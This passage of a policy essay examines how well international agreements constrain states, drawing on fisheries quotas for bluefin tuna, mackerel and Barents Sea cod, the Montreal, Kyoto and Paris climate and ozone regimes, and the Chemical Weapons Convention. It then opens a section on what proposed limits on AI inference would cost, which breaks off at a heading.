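Bluefin tuna can weigh several hundred kilograms and sell for high prices, especially in Japan. The eastern Atlantic stock, which breeds in the Mediterranean, is much larger than the western one. In the 1990s, fishing companies began netting live bluefin and fattening them in cages, which made the trade more profitable and the fish harder to count.

The table gives figures for the eastern stock in tonnes. The 2007 catch is an estimate by scientists at the International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas (ICCAT), and the later catches are rounded from members' reports.

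| Year | Scientific advice | Agreed total | Catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | About 15,000 | 29,500 | 61,000 |
| 2009 | 8,500 to 15,000 | 22,000 | 20,000 |
| 2010 | 8,500 to 15,000 | 13,500 | 11,000 |
| 2011 | At most 13,500 | 12,900 | 10,000 |
| 2014 | About 13,500 or less | 13,400 | 13,000 |
| 2018 | Gradual rise to 36,000 by 2020 | 28,200 | 28,000 |
| 2026 | 48,403, from an agreed formula | 48,403 | Not yet known |

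In 2007 the members set a total twice the advised level, and fleets then caught twice that total. In October 2009 Monaco proposed banning international commercial trade in Atlantic bluefin under CITES, the treaty on trade in endangered species. The ban would have cut off exports to Japan, which bought most of the catch.

ICCAT's members met the following month in Recife, Brazil. According to RTTNews' *ICCAT Slashes Atlantic Blue-fin Tuna Fishing Quota*, they could not agree to stop fishing altogether, but cut the 2010 total from a planned 19,950 tonnes to 13,500. They also shortened the season by a month for purse seiners, the boats that encircle shoals with nets. In March 2010 the CITES parties rejected Monaco's proposal by 68 votes to 20, with 30 abstentions.

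The timing suggests that the threatened ban helped bring about the quota cut, but the threat explains the fall in catches less well. Reported catches had already dropped to about 24,000 tonnes in 2008, before Monaco's proposal, as ICCAT required papers for each shipment of bluefin and put observers on large purse seiners. Members also kept the quota low for several years after the vote, when the threat was weaker.

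ICCAT had used trade measures before. In 1996 it told its members to stop importing bluefin from Belize, Honduras and Panama because boats flying their flags were undermining its rules. After Panama joined ICCAT and tightened its controls, members lifted the ban on its fish.

The recovery was partly luck, since an unusually large number of the bluefin born in 2003 survived. But those fish could rebuild the stock only if fleets left enough of them in the sea. In 2021 the International Union for Conservation of Nature moved the species from "endangered" to "least concern". Cheating has continued on a smaller scale. In 2018 Europol, the EU's police agency, estimated the illegal trade at 2,500 tonnes a year.

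In 2022 ICCAT adopted a management procedure for bluefin. Such a procedure sets in advance how much fleets may catch at each stock level, as SeafoodSource's *ICCAT adopts skipjack management procedure, increases Atlantic bluefin TAC* explains. Members can therefore agree on the rule before they know whether it will raise or lower the next quota.

States still argue about shares. ICCAT (2025) announced new totals and national quotas for 2026 to 2028 only after "extended discussions". The eastern bluefin total rose by 19 per cent to 48,403 tonnes. The EU received 25,164 tonnes, 3,661 more than before, according to World Fishing's *ICCAT boosts EU bluefin tuna quota*, but its share of the total fell from 53 to 52 per cent. Because the stock was growing, the EU could give up part of its share and still catch more fish. That concession would have been much harder in 2010.

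The same commission manages Atlantic yellowfin tuna, which has a total allowable catch but no agreed division among all the fleets. Catches have exceeded that total for 12 years. *Still no agreement for yellowfin tun allocation* (Bylett, 2026) reports that the members again failed to agree on shares in November 2026. Nobody circulated a common negotiating text until the eve of the last day. The comparison suggests that a total without national shares does not restrain any particular state. However, yellowfin also lacks some of the controls on bluefin, and several developing countries want to expand their tropical tuna fleets.

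### Northeast Atlantic mackerel

Until the late 2000s, the EU, Norway and the Faroe Islands held most of the mackerel quota. The fish then spread northwest. Iceland's catch rose from 363 tonnes in 2005 to 112,286 in 2008, according to ICES. Iceland wanted a share of the quota to match its catch, but the others offered less. The Faroes also wanted more, and their catch rose from 14,062 tonnes in 2009 to 122,050 in 2011. Greenland's catch rose from 62 tonnes in 2011 to 78,581 in 2014.

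Since 2010 each state has set its own quota or joined a partial deal. The table shows ICES's figures in thousands of tonnes, with newer figures for 2026. For each year from 2010 to 2025, the third column is the total of the quotas that states declared.

| Year | Advice | Total of quotas | Catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 545 | 532 | 661 |
| 2008 | 349 to 456 | 458 | 635 |
| 2010 | 527 to 572 | 885 | 877 |
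| 2014 | 927 to 1,011 | 1,392 | 1,402 |
| 2018 | 551 | 998 | 1,024 |
| 2023 | 782 | 1,188 | 1,057 |
| 2024 | 739 | 991 | 898 |
| 2025 | 577 | 761 | 755 (forecast) |
| 2026 | 174 | 299 (agreed by four states) | About 400 (forecast) |

Catches since 2010 have exceeded the advice by 39 per cent on average, although most fleets have stayed roughly within the quotas their own governments declared. Agreed shares had not always kept catches within the limit either. In 2004, the catch was 24 per cent above the agreed total.

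The newcomers got better terms by holding out. In 2014 the EU and Norway gave the Faroes 12.6 per cent of the total, more than twice their earlier share. That deal lapsed in 2020, when Britain left the EU's fisheries policy. Norway's catch rose from 212,000 tonnes to 294,000 in two years. IceNews' *Agreement reached for Northeast Atlantic mackerel quotas between Norway, Faroe Islands, UK* (2024) describes the next partial deal. Iceland joined a successor to that deal in December 2025.

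The Faroe Islands, Iceland, Norway and the United Kingdom's *Agreed Record of Fisheries Consultations* (2025) sets out these shares:

| State | Initial share | Share after transfers |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | 28.24% | 26.40% |
| United Kingdom | 25.36% | 30.55% |
| Faroe Islands | 13.35% | 12.00% |
| Iceland | 12.50% | 10.50% |
| All four | 79.45% | 79.45% |

The transfers are a kind of side payment, mostly in exchange for access to one another's waters. The arrangement runs through 2028, and after that a state must give 12 months' notice to leave.

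The four states set the 2026 total at 299,010 tonnes, 71 per cent above the catch ICES advised. That figure comes from ICES's normal rule, without the deeper cut for a stock below its critical limit. ICES put the chance that the stock would still be below that limit in 2027 at 57 per cent with this catch, 50 per cent with the advised catch and 39 per cent with no fishing. A government could reasonably doubt that reducing the risk by seven percentage points justified giving up 125,000 tonnes of mackerel.

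The bigger problem was the states outside the deal. The four states' shares came to about 237,600 tonnes, leaving 61,400 for everyone else. Russia claimed 67,548 tonnes, so the five quotas exceeded the total even without any catch by the EU and Greenland. Russia's claim was 22.5 per cent of the total, although its boats had taken only 9 per cent of the 2024 catch.

In 2026 the North-East Atlantic Fisheries Commission, the regional body for international waters, penalized Russia by capping its mackerel catch there at 1,495 tonnes from August, according to The Brussels Times' *EU-led restrictions slash Russian mackerel catch limits in tough new crackdown* (2026). Other members may not refuel Russian boats that exceed the cap or take fish from them at sea. Perishable News' *The European Commission Welcomes NEAFC Measures on Mackerel* (2026) adds that the EU, Britain and Iceland will also bar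 those boats from their ports. Russia can opt out of the cap under the commission's rules, but it can't make other states sell it fuel.

An earlier penalty had mixed results. In 2013 the Faroes more than tripled their share of a herring stock, and the EU banned imports of Faroese herring and mackerel. It lifted the ban a year later, after the Faroes cut their herring quota, though the quota was still nearly twice their former share. The Faroes could also sell fish to Russia, which made the ban less of a threat.

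A group of more than 50 retailers and suppliers has also spent five years calling for a quota-sharing deal, according to WeAreAquaculture's *Looming mackerel crisis in North East Atlantic*. The article reports that fleets caught over a million tonnes more than the advised limit in that time. No comprehensive deal followed.

The 2026 catch should still be about half the 2025 catch. In September 2026 scientists estimated the spawning stock at 3.2 million tonnes, just above the critical limit, and ICES doubled its recommended catch to 352,938 tonnes for 2027. Norway's marine research institute, Havforskningsinstituttet, attributes the improvement to the smaller catch and a fair number of young fish joining the stock. Its *Kvoteråd for pelagiske arter 2027* (2026) reports a 33 per cent risk that the stock will fall below the limit in 2028 even if fleets follow the advice.

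This advice looks good or bad depending on what it is compared with. Strong (2026), in *Industry welcomes mackerel stock increase*, reports that the Scottish industry welcomed the doubling and thought it vindicated the states that had set a higher total for 2026. NewsIreland.EU's *Scientists advise cutting mackerel catch* (2026) notes that the new figure is 11 per cent below the expected 2026 catch and quotes a conservation group's estimate that the stock has shrunk by 72 per cent since 2016.

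Before the autumn talks, Britain, Norway, Iceland, Greenland and the Faroes jointly asked ICES to test rebuilding rules that would still allow some fishing. The EU, the sixth coastal state, did not join the request. In October the Scottish industry was still calling for a deal among all six.

### When holding back pays

Fishing has an advantage over most other shared problems because the fleets that hold back can catch more within a few years. Suppose that leaving 100 tonnes in the sea today adds 150 tonnes to the catch five years from now. At a 5 per cent discount rate, that later catch is worth 118 tonnes today (150 / 1.05⁵). If all states hold back together and keep their shares, each gains 118 tonnes for every 100 it gives up.

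That gain depends on the existing fleets keeping their shares of the quota. If newcomers have taken 30 per cent of it by then, the existing fleets get back only 82 tonnes for every 100 they forgo, so they would do better to fish now.

A state that cuts its catch alone recovers only its own share of the extra fish, so it would need more than 85 per cent of the quota to gain from doing so. But when only two or three states share a quota, each can watch the others and respond the next season. In a body with dozens of members, such as ICCAT, a small fleet's restraint barely affects the stock.

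Norway and Russia share the cod and haddock of the Barents Sea almost equally, after setting some aside for other countries. Nilsen (2026) reports in *Norway and Russia agree to increase cod and haddock quotas* that in October 2026 they agreed on quotas for 2027 despite disputes over access to ports and fishing grounds. The total cod quota will rise by 14 per cent to 325,000 tonnes, according to Sedova (2026) in *Россия и Норвегия определились с общим объемом квот на 2027 год*. But agreement has not kept the stock large. The cod quota was nearly 900,000 tonnes in 2021, and much of the fall since then is due to several years with few young cod.

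Pacific bluefin shows how a crisis can help states agree on catch limits. After the stock fell to 2.6 per cent of its historic size, states adopted a rebuilding plan under which it recovered. In September 2026 the commission for the eastern Pacific adopted a long-term rule that will cut catches automatically if the stock declines again. At the same meeting, members failed to agree on a similar rule for three other tunas (De Augustinis 2026, *Pacific bluefin tuna will get some help*).

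### Evidence from many stocks

Judging whether quotas work in general takes more than a few famous stocks. The most useful comparison is probably a 2021 study in *Nature Sustainability* by Michael Melnychuk and colleagues. They reconstructed the management history of 288 fish stocks and tested how each stock changed after managers introduced different measures.

Formal rebuilding plans quickly lowered fishing pressure and did the most to help overfished stocks recover. Rules tying catch limits to stock size also helped, as did ratifying international fishing agreements. The more measures managers combined, the better stocks did.

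Following the same stock over time is better than comparing managed stocks with neglected ones, because rich countries tend to have both better management and other advantages. But a government that ratifies an agreement may be reforming its fisheries at home in the same years. A badly depleted stock may also recover partly because good breeding years happen to follow a new plan.

Ray Hilborn and colleagues (2020) assembled data on stocks that supply about half the world's marine catch and found that, on average, these stocks were growing. Regions with less developed management fished about three times as hard as regions with more developed management and had half the abundance. This large difference mostly reflects national management, so it is weaker evidence about bargaining between states.

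Sharing a stock seems to make it harder to manage. Stephanie McWhinnie (2009) compared about 200 stocks and found that internationally shared ones were more likely to be overexploited. Sarika Cullis-Suzuki and Daniel Pauly (2010) examined 18 regional bodies and found that two-thirds of the high-seas stocks they managed were depleted or overexploited. States often create such bodies for stocks already in trouble, so that figure doesn't show whether the bodies made things better or worse.

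The record has since improved for the most valuable species. Maria José Juan-Jordá and colleagues (2022) tracked the extinction risk of 52 populations of tunas, billfishes and sharks from 1950 to 2019. The risk to tunas and billfishes rose for decades and then fell after regional bodies reduced fishing pressure, while the risk to sharks kept rising. The same fleets catch many of these sharks in the same waters, but the regional bodies set far fewer limits on catching sharks. This supports the view that the limits reduced the risk to tunas and billfishes, although sharks also breed more slowly and would take longer to recover.

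### Newcomers, moving stocks and subsidies

A quota that helps a fish stock recover attracts claims to the larger catch from states that did not share in the earlier cuts. Refusing these states encourages them to fish outside the agreement, while admitting them leaves less of the catch for the states that made the cuts. International law gives coastal states and developing countries grounds to claim a share, but no formula for calculating it.

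Warming seas will cause more disputes like the one over mackerel. Juliano Palacios-Abrantes and colleagues (2022) projected that 23 per cent of stocks shared between neighbouring countries would shift their range by 2030, and 45 per cent by 2100 if emissions stay high. Shares based on past catches then allocate quota to states whose waters the fish have left. Shares based on current location would need constant renegotiation, and a state that expects to lose its fish has a reason to catch them before they leave.

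Subsidies make this worse because they keep more boats at sea than the stock can support. A trip that costs $55,000 and brings in $50,000 of fish loses money, but a $10,000 fuel subsidy makes it profitable. Rashid Sumaila and colleagues estimated global fishing subsidies at $35.4 billion for 2018, of which $22.2 billion increased fishing capacity. The owners of the extra boats then lobby their government for a larger national quota.

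The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Fisheries Subsidies, adopted in 2022, came into force on 15 September 2025, once two-thirds of the members had accepted it. It bans subsidies for three kinds of fishing:

- illegal, unreported or unregulated fishing
- fishing of overfished stocks, unless the subsidy or other measures aim to rebuild them
- fishing on the high seas where no regional body has authority.

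The agreement is narrow. It binds only the members that have accepted it, and a stock counts as overfished only if the coastal state or regional body responsible for it says so. Developing countries have a two-year grace period for subsidies for fishing in their own waters. Most importantly, the agreement does not ban general subsidies for fuel or new boats, which contribute most to excess fleets.

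Negotiators left those subsidies for later talks. If members do not adopt comprehensive rules by September 2029, the agreement will end unless they decide to keep it.

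## Whether states complied, and whether the treaties changed what they did

Keeping to a quota does little good if the quota is too high. Members of the International Whaling Commission stayed fully within its limits, but the whale population still crashed. In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) cite this case in a footnote as a warning, but they still think compliance deserves study in its own right. Their article came to represent one side of a long dispute over why states comply with treaties and whether they would comply with more demanding ones.

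### Two explanations for good compliance

Chayes and Chayes assume that states tend to comply. They call this an assumption because nobody can calculate an overall compliance rate. Iraq, for example, invaded Iran and Kuwait but respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia, and there is no sensible way to weigh the obligations it kept against those it broke.

They still find the assumption plausible. Governments have too little time to keep recalculating whether each treaty benefits them, so officials mostly follow the rules out of routine. States also negotiate the rules and can refuse to sign, so a treaty usually suits their interests reasonably well. When a state does break a rule, the cause is often vague wording, a shortage of money or skilled staff, or an economic change beyond its control. In those cases, clearer rules, technical help and more openness would work better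 than punishment.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, agree that states mostly comply, but argue that this may only mean that the treaties require little, since states avoid treaties they expect to break. They imagine a school district that cuts its orchestras' rehearsals and finds that they make about as few mistakes as orchestras in a rival district that made no cuts. The orchestras with fewer rehearsals may have switched to easier music.

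In their model, two countries each charge tariffs of 100 per cent, and both would gain if both charged less. But each would gain even more by cheating while the other complied. The only deterrent is that the other country would raise its own tariffs again for a while. With the values they assume, two periods of punishment are enough to protect a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 per cent. Even permanent punishment cannot protect a cut of more than about 37 per cent, because the gain from cheating grows faster than the benefits of the treaty as the cut gets larger.

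When a treaty requires states to give up more, Chayes and Chayes would expect most of them to keep complying if the rules are clear and poorer states get time and help. Downs and colleagues would expect more cheating unless the penalties also become stronger. They would also expect governments to foresee this and agree to weaker limits. Compliance with those limits would still look excellent, which makes their theory hard to test.

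Trade rules fit fairly well with the prediction that deeper commitments come with stronger enforcement. Countries accused of breaking the old world trade rules could veto the ruling against them. When states agreed to deeper trade commitments in the 1990s, they also removed that veto and made retaliation easier.

Arms control gives more mixed evidence. The SALT II treaty of 1979 allowed the superpowers' nuclear arsenals to grow by 50 to 70 per cent, so complying required little restraint. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s was much more demanding, and several navies broke it deliberately. The United States built two aircraft carriers of about 36,000 tons despite a limit of 33,000, and Japan cheated on a larger scale, often in secret. However, the superpowers made deep cuts in missiles under treaties around the end of the Cold War, without any formal penalties. Downs and colleagues reply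 that the Soviet Union was changing so fast that its earlier behaviour is a poor guide to what it would have done without those treaties.

### Did the Montreal Protocol ask for much?

Downs and colleagues describe the Montreal Protocol as a shallow treaty and point out that most of the early cuts in CFCs came before ratification. They relied partly on work that the economists Murdoch and Sandler later published as *The voluntary provision of a pure public good* (1997).

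Murdoch and Sandler asked whether the cuts in CFC emissions in the late 1980s reflected cooperation. The Montreal Protocol did not require reductions below 1986 levels until 1993, but many countries had already cut their emissions by then. If each government were acting in its own interest, richer countries would be expected to cut more, because they can afford more protection. Murdoch and Sandler found a nearly linear relationship between national income and emission cuts after controlling for other differences, such as political freedom. They concluded that the cuts were consistent with governments acting on their own.

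Wagner (2009), who later studied the timing of Montreal's ratifications, showed in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good?* that many of the emission figures were estimates made to fill gaps, and that they overstated the cuts. The method of filling the gaps also seems to have created part of the relationship between income and cuts. If a compiler knows only a region's total cut and divides it among the region's countries according to their income, richer countries will appear to have cut more, whatever they did. When Wagner repeated the analysis with the figures that governments had reported to the United Nations, the linear relationship disappeared.

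Murdoch and Sandler (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good and the Montreal Protocol*, replied that governments at the time were responding to the older data, which was the information they had. That is a reasonable argument for using the older data to represent what governments believed about each other, but a less convincing one for using it to measure how much each country had cut.

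Swanson and Mason (2002), in *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements*, reached the opposite conclusion by looking further ahead. They estimated from 1976–1988 data on about 30 countries that CFC production per person rose with income until income reached about $16,000 a head, in 1986 dollars, and then fell. Most of the world was far below that level. If countries had continued along the same path without the protocol, CFC production would have tripled in fifty years.

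That projection probably exaggerates the protocol's effect. Scientists established the link between CFCs and the ozone hole only at the end of the period, and governments that knew about it would surely have done more than they had in 1980, even without the protocol. The early target may have required little of the United States, as Murdoch and Sandler's argument suggests. But even a rough projection shows that the later targets, which led to a complete phase-out, required a great deal from countries such as China and India that would otherwise have kept expanding production.

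### Late factories in Russia and secret ones in China

In 1992 the parties to the Montreal Protocol set up an Implementation Committee, which examines possible breaches and recommends how to bring a state back into compliance (Earth Negotiations Bulletin). The parties adopted nine of the committee's proposed decisions in November 2025 (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2025).

Russia was the procedure's most important early case. It had inherited most of the Soviet CFC industry, and in 1995, with its economy in crisis, it said it could not stop production by the 1996 deadline. The other parties refused to give it more time. Over Russia's objections, they restricted its CFC exports, asked for regular progress reports, and made its foreign aid depend on those reports. Meanwhile, smugglers were selling Russian CFCs in western Europe and the United States. In 1998 a group of donor governments agreed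 to pay the factories to close, and production stopped at the end of 2000, almost five years late.

This case fits both theories. Russia's lapse was mainly due to economic collapse, as Chayes and Chayes would expect, and money solved much of the problem. But the parties also restricted Russia's trade and could withhold the money, so it is hard to tell how well the money would have worked without that pressure.

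The Montreal Protocol banned production of CFC-11, once a common ingredient in insulating foam, worldwide from 2010, and countries were reporting almost none. In 2018 scientists announced that emissions had been rising for several years. *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) used air measurements to trace much of the increase, usually estimated at about half, to eastern China. Chinese foam makers told visiting investigators from a campaign group that they knew CFC-11 was illegal but preferred it because it was cheaper.

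The Chinese government then cracked down on producers, according to Inside Climate News' *A New Study Closes the Case on the Mysterious Rise*. By 2019 global emissions had returned to their 2008–2012 average, and eastern China accounted for about 60 per cent of the fall, according to Science News.

The factory owners broke the ban deliberately to save money, probably without their government's approval. Publicity got the government to act without any trade penalty. That supports Chayes and Chayes's faith in openness, but stopping the production cost China as a whole very little. A government might be less willing to respond to publicity about an activity important to its economy.

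### The HFC-23 that nobody can account for

HFC-23, the waste gas that earned factories many credits under Kyoto, is a harder case. Since 2020, parties to the Kigali Amendment have had to destroy the gas "to the extent practicable" when they make certain refrigerants, and report how much they release. Their reports imply they release very little.

Scientists can check the total for HFC-23 by measuring the air. One part per trillion of the gas in the atmosphere corresponds to about 12,400 tonnes. In 2023 its concentration rose by 0.97 parts per trillion, or about 12,000 tonnes. Emissions must also have replaced the roughly 2,000 tonnes that broke down during the year, an estimate based on the 460,000 or so tonnes already in the air and a lifetime of more than two centuries. Total emissions were therefore roughly 14,000 tonnes, close to the 14,200 that Montzka, Burkholder and colleagues (2025)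 calculated with a more detailed model in *Response to Decision XXXVI/3*.

The table compares such measurements with the figures for 2024 in TEAP's *Response to Decision XXXVII/2* (2026), by the protocol's technical panel.

| HFC-23 | Tonnes in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Reported production as a waste gas | 23,809 |
| Reported emissions from the factories that produce it | 1,003 |
| Estimated emissions from other known sources | 500 to 2,500 |
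| Emissions calculated from air measurements | 13,000 to 15,000 |

About 10,000 tonnes of the gas a year are missing from the reports. At the protocol's conversion rate, this warms the climate as much as 148 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, roughly what the Netherlands emits in a year. The factories report destroying or reusing 96 per cent of the gas. If all the missing gas came from them, the true share would be a little over half.

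Some of the gap between reported and measured global emissions probably comes from China. Air measurements from a station in South Korea put eastern China's emissions at 5,600 tonnes in 2023, while China reported about 900 for the whole country. That difference accounts for about 40 per cent of the global gap. Most of the rest is unexplained. The regional estimates add up to only 43 per cent of global emissions, and none covers India, Russia, Mexico, Argentina or the United States in recent years. India reports no emissions from its factories, and no estimate from air measurements is available to confirm that.

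Reported and measured emissions had agreed well for two decades before the gap appeared in 2015. The gap widened as a few developing countries reported destroying more of the gas. The main buyer of Kyoto credits had recently stopped accepting those earned by destroying it, so some factories may have lost their reason to do so. An unidentified source could also explain the gap, but TEAP has looked for one and found nothing nearly large enough.

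In November 2026 the parties to the Montreal Protocol asked for more analysis and encouraged states to share measurements voluntarily. The Ozone Secretariat reports that they could not agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations, many of them in the global South, or on measures to improve licensing and reporting and to fight illegal trade. Without the existing stations, compliance on HFC-23 would look nearly perfect. AI inference leaves no gas in the air for stations to measure, so a treaty limiting it would depend more on what states and companies report or let inspectors see.

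The record on ordinary HFCs is better, though harder to interpret than official statements suggest. A Chinese vice minister said in September 2026 that China had exceeded its reduction targets, according to Xinhua's *China overfulfills ozone-depleting substance cut targets as climate efforts intensify* (2026). The vice minister compared current use with China's baseline under the amendment, not with an estimate of what China would have used without a treaty. EIA (2025), a campaign group, found that 14 of 122 countries had most recently reported use above their baselines. Eight of the 14 already had approved plans for reducing HFCs. Some of the reports were for 2023, before the limits applied, so the number of countries in breach may be smaller.

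### Kyoto's perfect record

Every country that remained bound by a target in the Kyoto Protocol's first period complied with it. Igor Shishlov, Romain Morel and Valentin Bellassen showed this in 2016, once the final figures for 2008 to 2012 were available. Of the 36 countries that took part fully, 27 emitted no more than their targets allowed. The other nine, including Japan, Spain and Norway, covered their excess emissions with permits and credits from abroad.

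The group as a whole beat its target by about 2.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, but Shishlov and colleagues estimate that about 2.2 billion tonnes of this was hot air from Russia and its neighbours. Favourable rules for counting forests also helped. If the United States and Canada had stayed in, the surplus would have been about 1 billion tonnes smaller. None of these factors alone explains the group's compliance, but together they make it much less impressive.

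Kyoto's compliance committee did enforce the reporting rules. In 2008 it barred Greece from emissions trading because the country's system for counting emissions was inadequate, and it lifted the ban later that year after Greece fixed the problem. Several eastern European countries went through the same process. Fixing a counting system is much cheaper than cutting emissions, so the penalty did not have to be severe.

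Economists have used several methods to answer the separate question of whether the protocol reduced emissions at all. Nicole Grunewald and Inmaculada Martínez-Zarzoso (2016) matched countries that had targets with similar countries that did not, and found that the targets reduced carbon dioxide emissions by about 7 per cent. Nada Maamoun (2019) built a synthetic control from countries without targets, as Dugoua did for chemicals, and also found a reduction of about 7 per cent, but for all greenhouse gases.

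Christian Almer and Ralph Winkler (2017) used a synthetic control for each major emitter separately and found hardly any evidence that the Kyoto targets had an effect. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because one country's emissions vary by several per cent with weather, recessions and fuel prices. A 7 per cent effect is therefore hard to detect in a single country even if it shows up in an average. But an average can mislead if some other policy affected most of the countries with targets. Most of them belonged to the European Union, which started a carbon market in 2005. The EU built that market partly to meet its Kyoto target, but might have adopted something similar anyway.

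Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr (2012) found a more worrying explanation for the 7 per cent. They studied 40 countries from 1995 to 2007. Countries keen on climate policy were more likely to accept targets, so Aichele and Felbermayr used membership of the International Criminal Court to predict which countries would accept them. Joining the court suggests that a government likes international commitments, but it should not directly affect emissions.

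They too found that domestic emissions fell by about 7 per cent. But the countries' carbon footprints, which include the emissions from making their imports, did not fall. If a German steel mill closes and Germany buys the same steel from China, German emissions fall but global emissions do not. The result depends on the assumption about the court, which may be wrong if governments that join it also tend to favour green policies. Still, leakage on this scale would mean that Kyoto's members complied and changed their behaviour without reducing the risk.

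### The gap under Paris

Missing a national target does not breach the Paris Agreement, so counting violations would reveal little. The United Nations Environment Programme instead compares governments' current policies with their pledges and shared goals. Its *Emissions Gap Report 2025* projected about 2.8 °C of warming this century under current policies, and 2.3 to 2.5 °C if governments carried out all their pledges. The agreement's goal is to stay well below 2 °C and to try for 1.5 °C.

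If governments failed to carry out their climate pledges, warming would be 0.3 to 0.5 °C higher. But even if they carried them out in full, warming would exceed the 1.5 °C goal by 0.8 to 1.0 °C, because the pledges are too weak. They would cut emissions in 2035 by about 15 per cent from the 2019 level, and meeting the goal requires a cut of 55 per cent. Downs and colleagues would predict this pattern for a treaty without penalties.

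Parties to the Paris Agreement have a legal duty to submit a new plan every five years, but many were late with their latest one. The plans for 2035 were due in February 2025. By the end of September, only 60 parties, which produced 63 per cent of emissions, had submitted or announced their targets, though dozens more did so by the end of the year.

The outlook has improved since 2015, when the same organisation expected policies to lead to well over 3 °C of warming. Cheaper solar power and batteries account for much of that change, and nobody has found a convincing way to separate their effect from the agreement's. Nearly every country joined at about the same time, leaving almost no outsiders for comparison.

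### Chemical attacks by members of the treaty

Most members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have complied with its ban, although some missed deadlines for destroying old stockpiles. The serious violations came from a few governments that thought chemical weapons would help them.

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, and its forces were dropping chlorine on opposition areas by the following spring. A joint investigation by the United Nations and the OPCW blamed the government for several chlorine attacks and for the sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, which killed about 90 people. It also blamed the Islamic State group for two attacks with mustard gas. In late 2017 Russia, Syria's ally, used its Security Council veto to end the investigation.

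Members of the convention got around the veto in June 2018 by voting 82 to 24 to let the OPCW identify who was responsible for attacks in Syria. Its investigators have since attributed at least five more attacks in 2017 and 2018 to Syrian forces, including one on Douma that killed 43 people. In April 2021 the members suspended Syria's right to vote and hold office in the organisation, the first time they had done this to any state.

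That mild penalty came eight years after Syria joined. Air strikes by the United States in 2017, and by the United States, Britain and France in 2018, were harsher but had no basis in the convention. Confirmed attacks became rare after 2018, perhaps because of the strikes, but also because the government had by then won back most of the territory it was fighting over. Inspectors got proper access only after rebels overthrew the government in December 2024.

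Russia was a harder case because it is powerful and can veto Security Council action. In 2017 the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed its whole declared stockpile. In March 2018 someone used Novichok, a nerve agent of Soviet origin, to poison the former spy Sergei Skripal in the English city of Salisbury. A local woman, Dawn Sturgess, later died after handling the discarded Novichok container. The OPCW confirmed the type of agent, and Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. In 2020 laboratories also found a Novichok agent in samples from the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Inspectors can verify that a state has destroyed the weapons it declared, but these cases suggest that Russia had kept or made others that it did not declare.

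The war in Ukraine brought accusations of more routine use. In May 2024 the United States concluded that Russian forces had used the choking agent chloropicrin, along with tear gas, to drive Ukrainian soldiers out of their positions. The convention allows police to use tear gas but forbids it as a method of warfare. The OPCW has found tear gas several times in samples from Ukrainian trenches, without saying who used it. Russia denies using it.

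The convention allows its members to suspend a state's rights, recommend joint measures against it and refer serious cases to the United Nations. They did much less against Russia. In 2019 they added the Novichok agents to the list of the most dangerous chemicals, and in 2023 Russia failed for the first time to win re-election to the OPCW's executive council. The heavier penalties came from individual governments, which expelled more than 150 Russian diplomats after the Salisbury attack and later imposed sanctions. Downs and colleagues had expected this, since they thought decentralised punishment would often work better than formal procedures. The penalties did not stop Russia, for which the expected military gains evidently outweighed them.

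Both governments committed these violations while fighting wars or pursuing enemies, when a state has the most to lose by giving up a weapon. Vague rules or weak administration do not easily explain the violations. The convention's good record elsewhere is therefore weak evidence of how states would behave if compliance put them at a disadvantage against a rival.

### Comparing many treaties at once

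Steven Hoffman and colleagues made the broadest attempt to measure whether treaties work (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2022). They collected 224 studies of treaty effects and combined the results of the 82 better ones. They found that treaties on trade and finance consistently did what their drafters intended, but those on the environment, human rights, security and other matters mostly did not.

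In those other fields, enforcement was the only design feature that seemed to improve results. Arrangements for transparency, oversight or complaints made no clear difference. This supports Downs and colleagues over Chayes and Chayes. But few of these treaties have real enforcement, and governments may agree to it mainly when they already intend to comply.

The most successful treaties are the hardest to include in such a review, because researchers usually compare members with non-members. When every state has joined, as with the Montreal Protocol, there is no comparison group. A finding that most treaties had no measurable effect could partly reflect which treaties researchers were able to measure.

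Stronger obligations may discourage states from joining a treaty, but other features can offset this. Thomas Bernauer and colleagues (2013) compared about 200 environmental agreements and found that tighter obligations were linked to lower participation, while assistance or a way to settle disputes attracted more members. Michael Gilligan (2004) argued that a treaty can combine demanding obligations with wide membership if it can set different limits for different states, because a reluctant state can then join without weakening everyone else's obligations. The Montreal Protocol did this successfully by giving developing countries more time to comply. The Kyoto Protocol exempted them from targets, which brought them into the treaty but was one reason the United States rejected it.

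All these comparisons are complicated by the fact that states choose which treaties to join. A well-known dispute about the International Monetary Fund shows how much this can matter. Its members can promise not to restrict payments for imports and similar transactions. Beth Simmons (2000) found that governments that made the promise did restrict payments less. Jana von Stein (2005) replied that governments usually made it only once they were ready to keep it, and that most of the effect disappeared after adjusting for this. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins (2005) then compared closely matched governments and again found a substantial effect. The results differed because each side accounted differently for a government's willingness to comply, which nobody can observe directly.

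Comparing the same state before and after it joins avoids some of these problems but creates another. A government that expects a treaty may raise its output before the talks to get a higher baseline. Auffhammer, Morzuch and Stranlund (2003) investigated this possibility for CFCs in *Production of Chlorofluorocarbons in Anticipation of the Montreal Protocol*. If a government does this, the treaty will appear to have removed output that the prospect of the treaty had encouraged.

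Even a perfect estimate of a treaty's total effect would not show which part of the treaty produced it. The Montreal Protocol's trade ban, its fund and the first large investments in substitutes all came within about four years and reinforced each other. All three affected China, which wanted to keep exporting refrigerators, insisted on aid before joining and needed the substitutes to comply. Because the causes arrived together and affected many of the same states, no statistical method can reliably separate their effects.

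## What a limit on AI inference would cost, and what could replace the lost use

No state has tried to limit AI inference, so any estimate of the cost has to start from proposed rules. Some would cap the speed of each AI system, and a few could lead to a cap on total inference. Others would leave inference uncapped and only monitor chips to check that nobody uses them for forbidden training. Most customers would barely notice monitoring or a high cap on speed, but a tight cap on total inference would affect nearly all of them.

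### What the proposals would permit

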